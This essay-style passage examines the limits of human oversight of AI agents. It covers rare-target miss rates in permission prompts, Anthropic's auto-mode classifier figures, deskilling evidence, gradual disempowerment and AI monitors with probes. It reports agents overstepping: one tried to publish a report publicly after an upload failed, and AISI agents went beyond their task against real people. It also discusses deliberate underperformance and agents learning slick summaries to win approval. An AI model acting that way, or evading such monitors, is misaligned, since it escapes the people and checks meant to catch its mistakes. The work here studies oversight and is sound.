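Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report them (a criterion shift of g = −1.80), but there was no clear effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be smaller. The shift was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Lapses of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to such lapses, based on an experiment with 60 people.

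Some reluctance to object is sensible. If one command in 200 is harmful, and blocking a safe command is as bad as approving a harmful one, a reviewer should want strong evidence before objecting. But if a needless refusal wastes a minute and a bad deletion destroys a week's work, the reviewer should object on slight suspicion.

Feedback can make the shift worse, although it helped people doubt a bad adviser in the experiments on over-reliance. Caruso and colleagues found a larger change in criterion when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A user who approves 100 commands and sees nothing break probably also learns to expect that there is nothing to find.

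Searching an image is simpler than reading a command. Most people can recognise a gun, but a user may read a command attentively and still not understand it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested a task closer to an agent user's job. Their 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent, which made a hidden mistake in two of them. The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden mistakes, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

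In two other tasks, the agent's mistake made an automatic test fail, so everyone could see it. Immediately after such a failure, people fixed half of the hidden mistakes (12 of 24), but when a task without mistakes came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that seeing a failure makes people careful only briefly. Better programmers fixed more of the mistakes, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

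### Anthropic's August 2026 figures

Anthropic published the largest test of permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most of them in Claude Code. Users approved 97 per cent of prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

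Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the experiment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

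Anthropic also reported how often one side caught what the other missed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the automated check, about 5 per cent, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the software's, so the commands it missed were evidently harder for people too.

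The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic then studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 on the ten-point harm scale meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of automatically checked ones.

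### How far to believe them

Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the result supports a change that makes the product more pleasant to use. It brought in outsiders for some of its other tests, including one on attacks through hidden instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded to that test by asking for more independent confirmation, and wrote that he would "dearly like" to be wrong about the dangers (Willison, 2026). The experiment with testers needs independent confirmation too.

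The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a deletion, and they may not have known which files in an unfamiliar project mattered. Developers working on their own code would probably catch more. But people tend to take more care than usual when they know someone is watching, and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous.

Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest were also more likely to get through 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects differences between the testers. The fall is still consistent with 75 years of research on vigilance.

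The flagged sessions are weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model graded the sessions, so any bias toward one mode would distort the gap. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If, hypothetically, they flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 automatic sessions, serious harm would occur in about 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all automatic ones, reversing the ranking. Without the real flagging rates, nobody can tell which mode is safer overall.

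Independent experiments found much higher human catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach, spending about eight seconds on each prompt.

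| Experiment | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action approved separately | 34 adults | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 actions | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden mistakes in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 command in a session | 14% |

The lowest rate comes from the experiment in which the bad action was rarest, as research on rare targets would predict. The experiments also differ in many other ways, such as Yan's use of prompts that described each action in plain language, so the whole difference can't be attributed to rarity. An agent in ordinary use presumably proposes something harmful far less than once in 18 actions, so Anthropic's setting is probably the most realistic of the four in this respect. I would treat 13.6 per cent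 as a rough figure for a bored reviewer, and wouldn't expect it to hold for someone protecting their own database.

The automated check's 89 per cent needs the same caution. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions, the check missed 17 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation, which used tasks where it was deliberately unclear what the user had authorised. Yan notes that this evaluation also found dangerous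 actions getting through.

### What a weak check is worth

In the earlier example of the internet contract, signing without asking was worth 4 on average and asking a perfect reviewer was worth 9. Asking a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of the bad contracts, and never refuses a good one, is worth

9 − 5 × (1 − 0.136) = 4.68.

At the 5 per cent testers managed late in a session, it is 4.25. The gain is so small that a reviewer who also refused 8 per cent of the good contracts would do more harm than good.

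Bad cases are also likely to be much rarer than one in ten. Suppose one action in 200 causes a loss of €50. Catching 13.6 per cent of these actions saves an average of 3.4 cents per prompt, while 20 seconds of the user's time, at €30 an hour, costs about 17 cents. The prompt saves more than it costs only if the harmful action would cost more than about €245. Clicking "allow" after a two-second glance costs less than 2 cents, so people who do this may be responding quite reasonably to prompts that are seldom worth more of their time.

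By the same calculation, human review is worthwhile when the stakes are high. A deleted customer database could easily cost €50,000, and at the same odds even this poor reviewer would save an average of €34 per prompt.

Reviewers may also catch more harmful actions when they get fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire, and finds that safety rises and then falls as an agent asks for approval more often. The study used AI models in place of human reviewers and only 125 actions, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not where it starts. Anthropic's figures allow a rough guess at the effect. Suppose one of 200 actions is harmful, and a reviewer catches 17 per cent of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that. If the agent asks about all 200, the reviewer has an 8 per cent chance of catching the harmful one. If a filter passes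 on only the 50 most suspicious actions, and has a 90 per cent chance of including the harmful one, the reviewer's chance of catching it is about 15 per cent.

Another remedy is to show people bad actions more often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its user still catches them. This might also keep people alert, though research on visual search offers only modest support for that. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

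### Reviewing the plan

Users who reject 39 per cent of plans but 3 per cent of actions are more engaged with the plans. A plan arrives once, before the agent has done much work, and it describes the job in terms the user knows. Someone who can't read a shell command can still see that a plan would replace the login page when they only wanted a new button.

Plans also reveal the kind of problem that most often makes users step in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent did so because the agent was about to run a risky command.

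The 39 per cent isn't a catch rate, though, because many rejections may mean only that the user preferred another approach or had thought of something else. To compare the two kinds of review fairly, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did in its prompts.

A plan also can't show what will go wrong later. In the invoice case, the plan to total the figures and email the auditor would have been sound, because the trouble began when the agent read the supplier's note. Someone or something still has to check the agent's actions, and the plan is useful for comparison. This matters because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described.

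### What replaced the prompts

The switch to auto mode began on 14 August 2026, though customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic said it would make the same change in most of its Claude apps.

Auto mode checks each action in stages. It first applies rules that forbid certain actions outright, which an organisation can set so that no later step can override them. The agent can then read files and edit those within the project without further review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits afterwards. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and if that decision is to block, it reasons through the case more carefully. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

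When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude asked the user what to do. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

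Anthropic's earlier test produced false alarms on only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. At that rate, 200 harmless actions would produce about one mistaken block, whereas manual mode might have produced 200 prompts. These figures are not enough to establish how far anyone can rely on one AI model to check another.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The person then sees only a few cases, the most suspicious ones. This could work better than constant prompts, because a rare request is itself a warning, as in Tong's warehouse example.

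Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that reviewing fewer actions helps users catch overreach. In one group, an AI model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users still approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 per cent among people who had to review every action. The prompts described each action neutrally and didn't explain the model's concern, so a clear warning might have worked better. Some users may also have liked what the agent proposed, since more than four-fifths of the group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

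Letting people set their own rules in advance did no better. A third group in the same experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They picked "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. People in all three groups said they felt in control.

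### What people still decide

Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier account of auto mode, it also wrote that auto mode's check does not replace careful human review for such changes. The user still sets the goal, approves or rejects the plan, and decides which actions the agent must never take.

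Some experienced users still check certain actions themselves. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode daily. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns it off when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, much as the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to see the email before it went out. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they see them. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website, so they describe satisfied users.

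Wu and colleagues' respondents, whom Anthropic didn't choose, wanted similar limits. About 65 per cent wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check when their instructions were ambiguous.

Most of these decisions are hard to reverse or affect other people, and there are few enough of them to review properly. If five of an agent's 200 daily actions are of this kind, a user could spend three minutes on each, long enough to open the script and read it, and finish in a quarter of an hour.

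## Loss of skill and the growing cost of taking decisions back

A user who takes three minutes to check a script before an agent runs it must still be able to read it. Long use of the agent may weaken that ability, because the agent does the work that would have kept the user in practice. If enough people lose the skill or never learn it, taking the work back from agents also becomes harder.

### Bainbridge's irony

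The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who thought human operators unreliable tried to automate them away, but left them whatever tasks nobody could automate. One of these was taking over when something went wrong. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The automatic system handles normal running, and a person takes over when it can't cope.
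2. People keep a skill by using it, and they get little practice while the system does the work.
3. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than normal running does.

Automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails, and the better the system works, the less practice they get. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

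Her paper covers three effects that are easy to confuse. The simplest is loss of skill. A practised operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was wrong.

Some operators never acquire the skill. In 1983, the people monitoring automated plants had often run them by hand before, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators would not have. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, since people understand and remember little of what they are taught unless they also practice it.

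Even a skilled operator can lose track of the current situation. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have time to do this.

Suppose an AI agent has done a family's accounts for five years. The father has forgotten how to fill in a tax return, and his daughter has never learned. The aunt is an accountant, but she doesn't know which bills the agent has paid this month. She could catch up in an evening, the father might need a few weekends, and the daughter would have to start from the beginning.

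### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Direct evidence that experts lose skills by using AI is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study that tested it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software for spotting polyps, which they then used on some days and switched off on others.

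Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In roughly the three months after it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, no better than before.

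The fall in detection rates has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, against 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those early rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

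Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose their skill at spotting polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the software was off. If so, their attention declined more than their skill, and their attention might recover quickly.

A Norwegian trial is consistent with that. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

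| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, so the effect may fade once people stop using AI altogether.

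The Norwegian result doesn't rule out lasting harm, though. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so more than a year of extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

### Learning to program with an assistant

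The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

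The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 per cent of the available points (the paper reports 17 per cent). On average they weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI.

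How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
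| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn. The comparison between the two randomised halves is much more reliable, but it covers only about an hour's work on one library. The participants were paid a flat fee and had no job that depended on knowing Trio. They used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with an agent, which requires even less effort from its user.

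Their result fits a wider pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that in experiments, people repeatedly do better work with AI but show flat or reduced ability afterwards, depending on how they use it. It also warns that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies can record how millions of people use AI at work, but those records don't measure learning, and the experiments that do are small.

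### Letting an AI decide personal matters

People can also hand over decisions they are still able to make. A man who could write to his estranged brother himself might have an AI write the letter and then send something he doesn't mean. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

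Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because it is rarely possible to tell from a conversation what someone truly values. They had Claude models rate each conversation. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe rating, given to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (under 1 per cent).

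Signs of actual harm were rarer, with users appearing to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always go back and tell Claude.

Some users had come to rely on Claude for the smallest choices, such as whether to shower or eat first. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't explain the rise. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles.

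The researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether anyone became less able to decide alone. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that relied on such ratings might therefore see little reason to change anything.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, a person has to follow its plan, know the subject and notice when something looks wrong. But the agent now does the work that would have built these abilities, and the person mostly approves it. According to research they cite, even experienced developers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because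 it passed its tests.

The claim that overseeing AI erodes skill is too broad if it covers every kind of oversight, because checking work closely is itself a form of practice. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who questioned the AI's code until they understood it scored highest, though two people are too few to settle the matter. The claim is much stronger for someone who passively approves an agent's work all day.

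Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make matters worse. A tired user approves plans without reading them properly. The developer counts those approvals as successes and uses them to train the next version. Training then favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes users even less likely to check the next round of plans carefully.

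Training an agent on human approvals could go wrong when the reviewer is tired. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attentive reviewer approves 95 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, so approval is a useful sign of quality. A tired reviewer approves 97 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones. If a slick summary raises the tired reviewer's approval of bad plans to 98 per cent, a bad plan with a slick summary will be approved more often than a good plan with a frank one. An agent trained on this reviewer's approvals would learn to write slick summaries before it learned to make better plans.

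No experiment has yet shown the whole loop, and the evidence for its parts is mixed. The thumbs-up ratings suggest that people reward some behaviour that weakens their judgment. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that learns from people's preferences and scores an AI's answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Developers also rely increasingly on feedback from other AI models, which would reduce both the harm from careless human approvals and the benefit of careful ones.

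Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support because its doctors showed no clear lasting decline, but they did the examination themselves while software marked polyps on a screen.

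### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies and recommend combining them. They mark two of the remedies as new proposals. They argue for the remedies but don't test them.

Deliberate friction, such as making users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, has the most evidence. The cognitive forcing experiments described earlier found that it can reduce over-reliance, but they measured mistakes in a single session, so they can't show whether a person who puts up with the friction for a year ends up more skilled.

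Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. The Polish clinics already did something similar by switching the software off on certain days, but detection on those days still fell. This result is discouraging, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who used AI every day, so nobody knows whether the days without it slowed the decline.

Regular practice without AI is the oldest of the three ideas. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practice on simulators instead. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought they should teach general problem-solving strategies. Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, but they cite no trial of this with AI agents.

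People who are told to work without AI may not comply. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings. These were online workers with an incentive to finish quickly, but office staff with a deadline have a similar one.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to check whether users are still paying attention, which could also keep people in practice. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling users afterwards which errors were planted might prevent that loss of trust.

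### When a whole firm delegates

An individual who regrets delegating a task can usually relearn it, but a firm may have nobody on staff who ever knew how to do it.

Suppose a firm uses an agent to check and pay suppliers' invoices. When the two clerks who used to do this retire, the firm doesn't replace them. It then promises suppliers payment within an hour, which clerks couldn't manage. To take the work back, the firm would now have to hire and train clerks and renegotiate with the suppliers.

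Suppose the agent saves the firm €60,000 a year. At first, the firm should drop the agent if its mistakes cost more than that. Three years later, taking the decisions back would also require a one-off €90,000 for hiring, training and new procedures. Spread over the following three years, that adds €30,000 a year, so the firm should now put up with mistakes costing up to €90,000 a year, even though the agent is no more reliable. The firm has also lost the people most likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

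Competition makes this loss of skill harder to prevent. The firm could keep two people in practice by having them process the invoices one day in ten. That would give up about a tenth of the savings, or €6,000 a year, on top of the cost of employing them. If the agent fails badly only once in 20 years, rivals that skip the practice will have lower costs in the other 19. When the agent does fail, the firm can't easily hire clerks from those rivals, because they no longer employ any.

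Mitchell and colleagues describe the end of this process as an organisation in which nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators also applies to a whole trade. Each firm may reasonably decide not to train beginners, expecting to hire experienced people when it needs them, but those people must first have been trained as beginners somewhere.

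### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, AI systems become better than people at more and more kinds of work, including making culture, and competition then pushes people out of their roles in the economy and other important systems. As those systems depend less on people, people become less able to keep them in line with human values, and may lose much of their power.

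The argument doesn't require any AI system to rebel or anyone to intend the outcome. Employees have some influence over a company because it needs them and they can refuse to work. A company that runs on agents has less reason to listen to anyone except its customers and owners, who may also use agents to make their choices.

Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If these human-AI teams produce work more cheaply, they could win with work that reflects human values less faithfully. A newspaper whose staff let an AI choose the stories might publish ten times as much as its rival, even if neither its editors nor its readers would have chosen those stories.

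Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority suggests a limit to how far people can keep control without doing the work. A boss who keeps the right to decide but lacks the information will usually approve whatever the subordinate proposes. Shareholders control companies where they have never worked, and pensioners vote, but shareholders and voters who depend on AI systems to tell them what is happening could find themselves in the same position as that boss.

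People could still lose a lot even if AI systems reliably did what their users want, because the pressure of competition would remain. Every firm in the invoice example could get exactly what it asked for from its agent, and the trade would still lose its clerks. Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar claim, that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and reply that it assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

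The argument is weakest on timing and on how far the process would go. Governments can require firms to keep trained staff, as they already require airlines to keep trained pilots, and customers sometimes pay extra for human work. The existing data also provide little evidence about whole societies. Neither a rate of one severe case in 1,300 conversations nor a lower rate would show whether people are losing influence over the economy.

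### Skills worth keeping

People have given up many skills to machines without regret, such as long division. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a traveller who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They don't count this loss as disempowering, because they use the term only when people need the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

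Losing a skill matters for oversight when a person needs that skill to notice that the machine is wrong or to carry on without it. A calculator hardly ever gets a sum wrong, so its user needs only a rough sense of the answer to catch a typing mistake. A driver doesn't need navigation skills to see that a GPS route leads into a lake. But an AI agent's mistakes can look like good work, so its user has to know the task well enough to tell the difference.

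Shen and Tamkin expect the ability to write code from memory to matter less as AI improves, but they say that supervising an AI still requires people to read code, find errors in it and understand the principles behind it. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, likewise says that people will need the skills to catch errors and guide the AI's output, although it sells a programming agent.

People may learn to check work mainly by doing it. Bainbridge thought that operators develop knowledge of how an industrial plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, using AI hurt people's debugging skills most, apparently because they made fewer mistakes of their own. Debugging is one of the skills people need to supervise AI.

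People can probably separate checking from doing more easily in some tasks than in others. Someone who uses an agent to find an internet contract doesn't need to remember how to compare 40 tariffs, as long as they can still recognise an unfair cancellation fee. A programmer may be able to learn to judge code by asking detailed questions about it instead of writing it. But a doctor checking whether the software has missed a polyp has to be able to find polyps without its help.

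## Using AI to monitor AI

When an agent produces too much work for people to check, or work they lack the skill to check, another AI system can check it. A monitor is a system, often an AI model, that reviews an agent's actions or written reasoning. One example is the automated check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors of this kind, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

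### More than anyone can read

The trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that by March 2026, OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' sessions over five months. Reading 20 million sessions in that time, at five minutes each, would have taken about 2,000 people working full time. A researcher cited in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) concluded from one security incident that people can't realistically monitor agents without using more AI.

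Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them understand the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the paper's experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. This result is better than the average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, and suggests that even a flawed model can help people with work they would struggle to judge alone. But the participants made every judgment themselves, whereas an AI monitor judges most cases and passes only a few to a person.

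### What a monitor can look at

Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is behaving as intended. In the typical arrangement, one of the most capable AI agents reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Its overview of the field, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four sources of evidence. For an agent that pays a firm's invoices, they might look like this:

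- Actions: the monitor sees that the agent paid €9,000 to a new supplier.
- Written reasoning, or chain of thought: this is the text in which a model works through a task step by step. The agent may have written that it found no purchase order and would pay anyway.
- Internal activations: these are the numbers a model computes as it works. Developers can train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise a pattern in them, such as a sign of deception.
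- Messages between agents: if one agent checks invoices and another pays them, the monitor can read what the first told the second.

Monitoring only an AI's actions works best when harmful actions look harmful. A payment to a fraudster can look like any other payment, and the monitor may need the AI's written reasoning to tell them apart. In the AISI report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor et al. (2026) consider written reasoning the most informative signal at present.

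*AI safety at the frontier* explains that probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. Developers have started to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced ways of reading a model's internals are still experimental. *Rogue AI agents* describes AISI's experiments on models that deliberately underperform. Probes for deception did well at first, while a monitor with access only to outward behaviour did worse as the tasks got harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes also did worse.

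### When a person steps in

A monitor may give a verdict, a score or a severity level. A serious enough result can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Layering checks this way lets a company run one that uses few resources on everything and reserve the more resource-intensive ones for suspicious cases.

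In the five months SecurityBrief described, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's staff. Many came from the company's own deliberate tests, and none reached the highest severity. If there were 20 million sessions, staff received one alert for every 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team could read carefully. OpenAI also said the monitor flagged every case employees had reported on their own, along with others they might have missed. That is encouraging, but it does not measure how many harmful actions both the employees and the monitor missed.

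OpenAI's system reviewed sessions afterward, and the company hoped a faster version could check actions before agents took them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI added real-time monitoring after its own agents went beyond their task during a security test and took sustained action against real people.

### One harmful action in 10,000

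Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is about 111 false alarms for each true one.

More generally, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, H the monitor's catch rate and F the share of harmless actions it flags, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

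bH / (bH + (1 − b)F).

Here, only 0.9 per cent of flagged actions are harmful. The monitor is still informative, since a flagged action is about 89 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But harmful actions are so rare that most alarms are false, even if the monitor wrongly flags only a small share of harmless actions.

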